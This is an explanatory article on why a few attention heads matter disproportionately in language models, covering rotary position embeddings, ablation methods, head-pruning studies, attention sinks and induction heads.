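# Why a few attention heads matter so much in language models, and what rotary position embeddings explain

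## Attention heads, rotary embeddings and what it means for a head to matter

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its stacked layers contains a set of attention heads, parallel units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model with seven or eight billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads, and their contributions are very unequal. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) switched off 87 of the 1,024 heads in OLMo-2-7B, an openly released model, chosen because they attended to a passphrase hidden in a long text. The model's recall of the passphrase fell from 100% to 0%. Switching off 87 other heads, picked at random, left recall at 100%. One of several proposed explanations for this imbalance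 concerns rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which most current models use to represent the order of tokens.

### What a head computes

The model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. The vector starts as a representation of that token alone. Each layer then uses it to compute updates, which are added back to the stream. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks (also called MLP blocks) compute these updates. Feed-forward blocks operate on one token at a time, so only attention heads move information between tokens.

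A head multiplies each token's residual vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors, commonly of 128 numbers each. The query of the current token determines which tokens match it. The key is what each token offers for matching, and the value is what it passes on. To update the token at position m, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token n up to and including m, and divides by the square root of the vector length d:

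score(m, n) = qₘ · kₙ / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight(m, n) = exp(score(m, n)) / Σⱼ exp(score(m, j))

The sum runs over all positions j up to m, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to fetch therefore still has to put its weight somewhere, and it often goes to the first token, an "attention sink". In a long text, a good match also needs a much higher score than the other keys to get most of the weight. Suppose that one key among 4,096 scores 5 points above all the others, which score equally. The exponential gives it 148 times the weight of each other key, but only 3.5% of the total, because there are so many others. With a lead of 10 points, it gets 84%.

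The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the product to the current token's residual stream.

Textbooks usually describe the results of all the heads in a layer as being joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. Heads in a layer are therefore independent and additive, so a researcher can delete one by dropping its term from the sum. Heads in different layers are not independent, because every later component reads the altered sum.

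Elhage and colleagues also split each head into two circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head moves and how it writes it. Because the two are separable, a head can attend to exactly the right token and still write nothing useful. A map of attention weights shows only the QK half of the computation. RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so it directly affects only where the head reads from.

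In the original design, multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention complicates the counting of heads because several heads share one set of keys and values but have their own queries, which saves memory on long texts. Llama-3.1-8B shares keys and values among groups of 4 heads and Qwen2.5-7B among groups of 7, while OLMo-2-7B does not share them. Zeroing one head's output still works the same way in a grouped model, but editing a shared key affects every head in the group. Sharing keys does not seem to make heads do the same job. When Bayram looked for heads that attend to the hidden passphrase, the Qwen groups with at least one such head had an average of 2.1 out of 7.

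### How RoPE puts distance into the score

The dot product of a query and a key does not depend on the positions of the two tokens, so a matching word scores the same whether it came 2 tokens ago or 2,000. Models get some indirect information about order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, but most models add an explicit position signal. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embeddings, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common choice for both multi-head and grouped-query attention.

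*Rotary Embeddings*, a 2021 post by the open research group EleutherAI, derives a way to change each query according to its position m and each key according to its position n so that their dot product depends only on the two original vectors and the difference m − n. In two dimensions, rotating the vectors does this. The angle of rotation must grow by the same amount from each token to the next, so the only constant to choose is the rotation speed ω, in radians per token.

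To see that it works, take one pair of dimensions and draw the query and the key as arrows in a plane. The query has length |q| and points at angle α; the key has length |k| and points at angle β. RoPE turns the query by mω and the key by nω, so that they now point at α + mω and β + nω. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

|q| |k| cos(α − β + (m − n)ω)

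The score depends on the positions m and n only through their difference, so a query at position 7 and a key at position 4 give the same score as the same query and key at positions 1,007 and 1,004. Rotation also leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) summarizes the method as adding a relative phase while preserving the vector's norm.

A real head has many more than two dimensions. RoPE divides them into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. Dot products add up across dimensions, so the score before scaling is a sum of cosines, one for each pair i from 0 to d/2 − 1, with r = m − n for the distance:

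Σᵢ |qᵢ| |kᵢ| cos(αᵢ − βᵢ + rωᵢ), where ωᵢ = θ^(−2i/d)

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, write the same sum with rotation matrices. Their proof uses the fact that transposing a rotation reverses it, so the two rotations combine into a single rotation by the relative distance. The constant θ is the base, which is 10,000 by default. The developers of several newer models have raised it, for example to 500,000 in Llama 3.

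Implementations differ in which dimensions they pair. Some pair neighbours, as in the usual presentation of the formula, while many others pair dimension j with dimension j + d/2. The mathematics is the same either way, but anyone who wants to delete a head's slow dimensions has to know which convention the model uses. Under the second, the slow dimensions are at the end of each half of the list, not all at the end of the whole list.

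Consider a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000. It has 64 pairs. The fastest turns 1 radian per token, a full turn in a little over 6 tokens. The slowest has ω = 10,000^(−126/128), about 0.000115 radians per token, and needs some 54,000 tokens for a full turn. Now let the query and the key have length 1 in every pair and point the same way before rotation. Each pair then contributes the cosine of its accumulated angle, leaving out the division by √d:

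| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per full turn | Distance 1 | Distance 1,000 | Distance 1,001 | Distance 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.39 | −0.95 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.83 | 0.86 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.000115 | 54,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Moving the key one token, from distance 1,000 to 1,001, changes the fastest pair's contribution from 0.56 to −0.39, while the slowest pair's stays near 0.99. A fast pair is therefore sensitive to exact distance and poorly suited to storing a match that should count at any distance. Over a few thousand tokens, a slow pair behaves almost as if there were no rotation, so its contribution barely differs between neighbouring tokens. But even the slowest pair's contribution falls to 0.40 at 10,000 tokens and reaches zero at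 about 13,600, a quarter turn.

Raising the base slows every pair except the fastest. With θ = 500,000, the slowest pair of the same head needs about 2.6 million tokens for a full turn. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 46 of the 64 pairs complete at least one full turn when the base is 10,000, but only 32 do when it is 500,000. The larger base therefore gives the head 14 more pairs whose angles never repeat within the text.

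Su and colleagues listed as one benefit of RoPE that the link between tokens weakens as they move apart. In the table, the fast pairs oscillate without decaying. Any decline in the total must come from the 64 cosines going out of phase with one another. Barbero and colleagues dispute that this decay is the main reason models benefit from RoPE.

### What ablation measures

A head matters if the model gets worse at something without it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure this as the difference between the model's result on a chosen measure with the component disabled, or ablated, and its result when intact. The size of the gap depends on the measure, the texts, and what replaces the missing output, since the later layers still need an input.

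Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text, drawn at random. All three remove what the head computed about the current text, but they differ in how much else they disrupt. Li and Janson separate two effects of ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed, and only this effect reflects what the head contributed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement carries misleading information, either because it fits a different text or because it conflicts with everything else in the residual stream.

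Zero is a particularly awkward replacement for a head's output. If that output always includes some constant part, later layers adapt to it during training, and removing it can put them in states that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that its procedure had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

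Li and Janson estimated how much of a measured gap is spurious by searching for the constant replacement that damages the model least, which they call optimal ablation. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage, because a random choice among constants does at least as much damage on average as the best constant. They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resample ablation and 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation. So on this task, most of the gap under zero ablation comes from the zeros themselves. The methods also rank components differently. Compared with a reference method that replaces each output with the one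 from a matched sentence with different names, zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.59 and mean ablation 0.83.

These results bear on the knockout in OLMo-2-7B because Bayram used zero ablation. The random control shows that zeroing 87 heads does not wreck the model in general. But it cannot rule out that the 87 selected heads have unusually large constant outputs, whose removal would disrupt the model more than removing the outputs of typical heads. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would settle this.

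### One head, many heads, and the whole task

Removing heads one at a time can miss their importance. If two heads do the same job, deleting either one changes little, but deleting both does severe damage. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace this limitation to the assumption that components contribute independently. A strong model can also do so well on an easy test that a small loss of ability doesn't lower its score. Bayram ran into this when zeroing 16 of the 128 dimensions in one head of OLMo-2-7B at a time. Recall stayed at 100% for each of the 30 heads that attended most strongly to the passphrase. Zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions in all 30 heads at once lowered it to 88.5%. Finding that no single head matters is therefore weak evidence that the heads don't matter as a group.

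Removing enough of any network will hurt it, so testing a large set of components requires a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a random control with the same number and types of components as the set under test. It scores necessity as the accuracy after the control ablation minus the accuracy after the real one, divided by the accuracy of the intact model. The OLMo-2-7B knockout scores (1.00 − 0.00) / 1.00 = 1, the maximum.

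A set of heads is necessary for a task if the model fails at the task without it, and sufficient if the set can do the task alone. Knocking out 87 heads doesn't show whether they are sufficient. Testing that requires keeping them and ablating everything else. The same recall may also depend on heads in earlier layers that mark the passphrase as important, on feed-forward blocks that store the meaning of the question, and on other parts that no one removed.

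A set of components may be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task, in which case removing it reveals nothing about how the model does that task in particular. Li and Subramani tested for this across six tasks and five models. They found the set of components behind each task, called a "circuit", and compared the harm from ablating a task's own circuit with the average harm from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The harm was about the same, differing by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The result held when they repeated the test with mean ablation.

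The circuits in that study include whole feed-forward blocks as well as attention heads. Of the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, so the results shouldn't be read as findings about attention heads alone. The same test still applies to heads, though. Anyone who claims that certain heads serve recall needs to show that other abilities survive their removal, which requires at least two measures.

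### Perplexity and the needle test

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is calculated from the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. In a comparison by EleutherAI, a small model had a perplexity of 15.78 (a loss of 2.759) with rotary embeddings and 16.59 with learned absolute positions.

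The needle-in-a-haystack test measures whether a model can find and repeat one fact. In the version Bayram used, the needle is the sentence "The secret passphrase is CODE.", with five random letters and digits in place of CODE. It is inserted at a set depth between 10% and 90% of the way through unrelated text from public-domain books. The question "What is the secret passphrase?" follows the text, and an answer counts only if it reproduces the code exactly. Because the code is random, the model cannot know it from training or guess it from context, so the test isolates copying from the text. The knockout experiment used texts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, with 50 samples at each length.

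The two measures can give different results because perplexity is an average over all tokens, and few tokens in ordinary text depend on copying a fact from far away. Suppose a text of 4,096 tokens has five that can only be predicted that way, and an ablation makes the correct token at each of these places 22,000 times less probable, which adds 10 to its loss. The average loss rises by 50/4,096, or 0.012, so perplexity goes up by only 1.2% even though the model can no longer copy distant facts.

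Measurements show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The ablation that lowered recall in OLMo-2-7B from 100% to 88.5% raised perplexity on plain text from 2.17 to 2.19, or 0.9%. A perplexity near 2 is very low for prose, which suggests the text was easy to predict, so the exact ratio may not hold for harder text.

The needle test distorts in the other direction, because requiring an exact match makes gradual damage look like near-total failure. If a model gets each of the code's five characters right 90% of the time, independently, it reproduces the full code in 59% of trials. If it gets each one right half the time, it does so in 3%. A model with zero recall never produced the whole code, but it may have produced parts of it.

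## Removing heads in bulk: how unevenly their contributions are spread

The lopsided results of knocking out heads in OLMo-2-7B have a precedent. In 2019, two years before RoPE appeared, two research groups removed many attention heads from trained models and lost very little quality. The groups used models that were small by today's standards, but they raised a question that is still open: do most heads do nothing, or do they do things that the usual tests don't measure?

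### Two pruning studies from 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested two trained models. The first translated English into French, using an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. It had three sets of 96 heads: one inside the encoder, one inside the decoder, and one through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. The second was BERT, an early language model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

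They began by zeroing one head at a time. For translation they used BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a single encoder head changed the score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in four of those cases the score improved. The largest drop was 0.53 points.

Next they removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. In most layers the score hardly changed, but in the last layer connecting decoder to encoder it fell by 13.56 points. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, objected that this was an "oracle" result, because picking the best head requires knowing the test scores in advance. The paper includes a check with heads chosen on separate data, where the drop in score from keeping one head was not statistically significant in half of the translation model's layers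 and all of BERT's.

To remove heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed a ranking. They multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and calculated how steeply the loss L changes with ξ:

importance = average over texts of |∂L/∂ξ|

A single forward and backward pass through the model gives this slope for every head at once. Removing the lowest-ranked heads first did not noticeably hurt quality until 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, were gone. Quality then dropped sharply. Both models therefore needed most of their heads, even though almost any one head could be removed alone with little effect.

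In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English-to-Russian translation model, then continued training with a penalty meant to reduce the number of open gates. That number has no useful gradient, so they made each gate random and penalized its probability of being open. The gates settled almost fully open or almost fully closed. The model lost 0.15 BLEU on a standard translation benchmark with 38 of the 48 heads removed, and 0.25 on film subtitles, which are easier, with 44 removed.

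When Michel and colleagues cut the encoder to 20% of its heads without further training, BLEU fell to around 30, about 6 points below the intact model. Voita and colleagues kept 21% of their encoder heads, with retraining, and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The models and languages differ, but retraining probably explains the gap, because it lets the surviving heads take over the work of the removed ones. Pruning with retraining therefore shows how few heads a model could manage with, while ablation without retraining comes closer to showing how many it uses.

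Voita and colleagues also looked at which heads survived. They had already sorted many of the heads by role. Positional heads put their largest weight on an adjacent token at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject or object, more accurately than a guess based on the usual distance between them. One head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, every role was still present, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to be removed. Kadem and Zheng's review of head ablation incorrectly cites this study as finding the opposite, that positional heads were among the least important.

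None of these models used RoPE, so an uneven spread of importance doesn't require it. Training seems to produce the unevenness. Michel and colleagues repeated their pruning at successive stages of training a smaller German-to-English model. In the first two passes over the data, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept 85–90% of its score.

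### Heads that current models can do without

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They called a head inactive on a given input if zeroing its output didn't hurt the model's performance, and compared 12 scores for identifying such heads in advance.

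The 12 scores come from six measurements, each taken both raw and relative to the other heads in the same layer. The first two are the average attention weight on the first token and the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a few tokens get nearly all the weight. The next two are the length of the first token's value vector and the average length of the value vectors across all tokens. The last two are the length of the head's output vector at the last token and the average length of its output vectors over the whole text.

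For every input, the researchers computed a score for each head, zeroed the heads whose scores fell on the inactive side of a threshold, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. On average, they could zero 12.18% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. The share ranged from 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% in one fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B. Of the scores they tested, a head's average output length relative to its layer was the most reliable, ranking first in 8 of the 14 models.

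The 12% figure is somewhat high because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after the results were known. The heads that can be removed change with every input, so a head that is idle on a chemistry question may be active on a history question. Fine-tuning also affects the removable share in a way that is hard to explain. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of their scores, yet the removable share rose from 8.3% in the base OLMo-2-7B to between 19% and 21% in its fine-tuned versions, and fell from 17.1% to 11.0% in Llama-3.1-8B.

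The base OLMo-2-7B figure amounts to about 85 of 1,024 heads per input, almost exactly the number that Bayram removed in the passphrase experiment. Zeroing heads with small outputs lowered MMLU scores by at most 1%, whereas zeroing heads that attend to the passphrase eliminated recall. The tests are different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the number of heads removed is a poor predictor of the damage.

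### A few heads that a task depends on

At the other end of the distribution, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that one ability needs and others don't. The obvious method is to zero each head in turn, leave out the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeat. Finding five heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way takes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues needed only 100 in their main experiments.

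Their method zeroes a random subset of heads, measures accuracy on the task, and does the same again with other subsets. They assume that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each one. Every evaluation then gives one linear equation:

accuracy = baseline + sum of the effects of the removed heads + error

A hundred equations normally can't determine 1,024 unknown effects, but they can if nearly all the effects are close to zero. This is the central result of compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing. The researchers solve for the effects with Lasso regression, which minimizes the error plus a penalty on the total size of the estimated effects. The penalty makes most estimates exactly zero, leaving a short list of heads that seem to matter.

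Zeroing the top five heads from that list had these effects on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks:

| Model | Fall on GSM8K (percentage points) | Fall on MBPP (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
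| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered the average over four general benchmarks by at most 1.3 points, and removing the programming heads lowered it by at most 3.7. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities in fewer heads. The Llama results loosely fit that conclusion, but the Qwen results don't.

Five may be more heads than the task needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing just two, head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, caused 35 points of the 40.6-point drop. Earlier work that Bair and colleagues cite had found the same pair by studying how the model does arithmetic. One tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The remaining three heads' place in the top five is much less certain. With 100 evaluations, only a third of the researchers' top five matched the top five from zeroing heads individually,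 and with 300, about half did.

GSM8K may be more fragile than the general benchmarks. It requires a long written solution, in which one mistake makes the final answer wrong, while on the general benchmarks the model only has to choose between given answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the heads picked on GSM8K also cut accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test that is multiple choice.

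The clean separation between tasks holds only for the heads that remained after Bair and colleagues set aside what they call universal heads, whose removal damaged performance on everything. Universal heads are mostly in the first two layers. Without head 29 in layer 1 (counting layers from 0), Llama-3.1-8B lost 81.3 points on mathematics and 37.9 on the general benchmarks, and it often repeated one sentence over and over. Shared components may be part of the reason Li and Subramani, who kept them in their circuits, found so little difference between ablating a task's own circuit and ablating another task's. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads but removed most of the others, the model performed poorly, so the task-specific heads are necessary for the task but far from sufficient.

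Some heads seem to do harm, at least on some inputs. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, on ten kinds of gap in Java programs. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's attention maps whether its next token would be correct, and the classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the kind of gap. They then zeroed between one and 800 of the heads that had most influenced the classifier and recorded how the model's predictions changed.

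Removing a few heads raised accuracy. The largest gain was in predicting the end of a line, where the 15-billion-parameter model gained a net 271 correct answers out of 2,000. Removing hundreds reduced accuracy to zero. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, the collapse came after 100 to 400 removals, depending on the gap and on how the researchers selected the heads. When they removed the same number of heads at random, accuracy declined gradually.

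The gain is less useful than it looks because Katzy and colleagues built each sample from 1,000 predictions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong, which favours any intervention that changes answers. Suppose the 271 came from correcting 321 wrong answers and breaking 50 right ones. If the model had started out 90% accurate, the same rates over 2,000 predictions would correct 64 answers and break 90, for a net loss. Removing a few heads helped and removing many ruined performance, whether the heads were linked to correct or incorrect predictions. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads settles the competition, but they haven't tested this.

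### No evidence for a power law

None of these studies fits a power law to head importance, although a few dominant heads and a long tail of minor ones would be consistent with one. Under a power law, importance would fall as a fixed power of rank. The studies report rankings, thresholds and counts, which show that the distribution is steep but don't establish its shape.

The published numbers are poorly suited to fitting a power law anyway. In Michel and colleagues' encoder table, the four significant losses are between 0.31 and 0.53 BLEU, and the other 92 heads show either gains or changes that can't be separated from noise. A power law describes how importance falls over several orders of magnitude, so four points within a factor of two are not enough to distinguish it from an exponential decline or from a few important heads above a flat background. Bair's method can't measure the tail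 either, because Lasso sets small effects to zero by design.

A deeper problem is that heads don't have fixed importances that one could rank. Removing 80% of the encoder's attention heads lowered BLEU by about 6 points. If the 96 effects in the encoder table were additive, removing every head would instead have raised it by about 2.6.

### Idle heads and the attention sink

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that many heads have no useful function on most inputs, so the few that do stand out. But an inactive head still produces output, because softmax weights always add up to 1. If none of 4,096 tokens matches and all score equally, the head adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream, where this average acts as noise for later layers.

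A head can avoid this by giving one token a high score and a value vector close to zero. If the first token in a 4,096-token text scores 13 points higher than every other token, it gets 99% of the weight. If its value vector is also near zero, the head's output shrinks to about 1% of the average it would otherwise write. The first token is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this need to put surplus weight somewhere as a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks.

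Theoretical work gives a reason why some heads are idle. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the answer depends on one relevant token. Heads that don't attend to that token have to attend to irrelevant ones. If the data contain F hidden features and the model has H heads, nearly H − F heads can be removed without significant loss, leaving about one per feature. With a modified softmax whose weights can add up to less than 1, the surplus heads attend less to irrelevant tokens. This is a toy problem, though, and nobody knows how many "features" a language model has in this sense. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also predicts both specialized heads and heads that are safe to prune, but for a different reason. Splitting the available query and key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between different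 relations, up to the point where each head has too few dimensions to represent its relation.

Sinks do not depend on RoPE. BERT has them on its separator tokens and full stops. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, found them in the BLOOM models, which use ALiBi instead. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. In four BLOOM models, between 31% and 44% of heads put most of their attention on the first token.

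### Are sink heads dispensable?

Attending to a sink is better understood as a state that a head can be in than as a sign that the head is useless. According to figures collected in a survey by Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and other widely used models, which is too many for all of them to be dispensable. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B by Guo and colleagues, in which the harm from zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, where most of the text is code. A head could be active on GitHub text even if it was dormant on Wikipedia text.

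A more direct test is to select heads by how much weight they give the first token and zero them. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did this, they could remove only 4.61% of heads on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%, compared with 12.18% using their other scores. In the base OLMo-2-7B they could remove 0.42%, or about four heads. But the result depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-14B, weight on the first token was the best of all 12 scores. Schallon also cites a 2026 study by Sok and colleagues in which removing strong sink heads from Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had a negligible effect on MMLU.

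Head 31 in layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found, looks like a clear counterexample. It attends overwhelmingly to the first token, yet zeroing it lowered scores by 47.0 points on programming and 13.2 on the general benchmarks. Bair and colleagues suggest the head may help set up the sink that other heads use.

Some of the damage from zeroing head 31 may instead come from removing a constant vector that later layers have adapted to. Llama models start every text with the same special token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text. A head that attends only to this token writes the same vector every time, and that vector carries no information about the text. Mean ablation would leave the vector in place and show how much of the damage comes from removing it.

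The same reasoning explains why the length of a head's output vector is a better guide than its attention weights to whether the head can be removed. Zeroing a sink head is harmless only if the sink's value vector is small. Otherwise, the head adds a fixed offset that the rest of the model relies on.

Schallon objects to removing sink heads for a different reason, arguing that they are damaged rather than superfluous. In two rounds, he reset the query, key and value weights of 147 heads in a BLOOM model to random values and retrained them with almost everything else frozen. The number of heads he classes as healthy, meaning only that they do not attend mainly to the first token, rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity improved from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training texts but worsened from 21.45 to 28.76 on his own held-out prompts. A version trained on general web text improved from 32.42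 to 29.30 on unseen web text, but any additional training on similar data might have produced some of that gain. The experiment shows that sink heads can learn to attend elsewhere, but not whether the model needs them to do so.

Idle heads therefore explain some of the imbalance, but not most of it. If roughly one head in eight is inactive on a given input, then most of the 87 heads in Bayram's random control were probably active, yet removing all 87 left recall of the passphrase at 100%. The contributions of the active heads were presumably unnecessary for recall or replaceable by other heads.

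### Compensation for missing heads

When a head is removed, later components can make up for part of what it did. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda studied it as self-repair.

Suppose a head adds 3 points to the model's score for the correct next word, and later heads add 2 points more than usual when it is removed. The ablation then shows a loss of only 1 point, so the head looks a third as important as it was. Something like this can happen even if the later heads haven't learned a backup role. Transformers typically rescale the residual vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. If removing a head's output shortens the vector, the rescaling magnifies everything that remains, including any other evidence for the correct word.

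Compensation makes heads look less important than they are, so it is a serious problem for claims that a head does nothing. It is less of a problem for results that show large damage. If removing two heads lowers the mathematics score by 35 points, that is the drop after any compensation by the rest of the model. Removing heads in groups also helps, because it can remove a head's backups along with the head itself. Michel and colleagues found that ranking heads by the slope of the loss gave better pruning results than ranking them by the damage from individual removal. This fits the idea that individual removals hide some heads' contributions, but it doesn't prove that compensation is the reason.

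Zeroing has the opposite bias. It can make a head look more important than the information it carries would justify, as with head 31. All the ablation experiments described here, from Michel and colleagues to Katzy and colleagues, set outputs to zero. This bias casts little doubt on their findings that certain heads are dispensable, because a model that still works after a crude replacement would probably work after a gentler one. The size of the losses from removing the most important heads is less certain.

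### Whether a head is the right unit

All these counts assume that a head is a meaningful unit. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, built a tool for inspecting what a head does across a large and varied body of text, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

One early-layer head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. It also joins the pieces of years, which the model's tokenizer splits in two, so that in "1776" it attends from "776" back to "1". It does the same for the pieces of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. Zeroing the head would impair all three, but a benchmark that tests only one of them would not reveal the other two.

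Another head was thought to pick the answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it more generally copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, though they aren't fully convinced that this is a single function. Labels such as "mathematics head" deserve the same caution, because they are based only on which scores fell when the head was removed, among the tests that someone ran.

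Conversely, one function may be spread over several heads, none of which looks important alone. Single-head ablation would miss such a function, which would be a more fundamental problem for the method. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Bair and colleagues have a weaker hint from some models with grouped-query attention, where several of the heads that a task needs belong to the same group. They think this suggests that the shared keys and values may matter as much as any one head's queries.

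## Removing induction heads and task heads

Induction, the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, is the best-understood function that a head can't perform alone. It takes at least two heads in different layers, with the later head depending on the earlier one's output. Another reason some heads matter more than others may therefore be that later heads can't work without them.

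### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

If a text begins "Ada Novak met Tom and Ada", with one token per word, a model can predict that "Novak" is a likely next token even if the name was not in its training data.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the current residual vector. The vector at position 2 then represents "Novak" preceded by "Ada", and the vector at position 3 represents "met" preceded by "Novak". In a model with RoPE, the fast-rotating pairs let a head single out the token one step back.

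In a later layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token, "Ada" at position 6, and its keys from the marks. The mark at position 2 matches, so that position gets most of the weight. The word there, "Novak", has almost no effect on the match. The head's value and output matrices then copy "Novak", which makes it more probable as the next token.

A single standard layer can't do this. Whether position 2 is a good match depends on the token at position 1, but a head computes each score from only the two vectors it compares. Some earlier head has to put the information there. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, checked this reasoning by building the missing step into the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it, in proportions that the model learned for each head:

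new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁, with s between 0 and 1

One-layer models normally gain little from distant context. With mixed keys, they gained much more.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way to get the same result. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the previous "Ada" and copies its position, and that the induction head then attends to the next position. This method uses the position vectors that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream, and RoPE adds no such vectors.

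### Induction heads in training and in ablations

When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it then and raises the predicted probability of that token. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which no model could have memorized.

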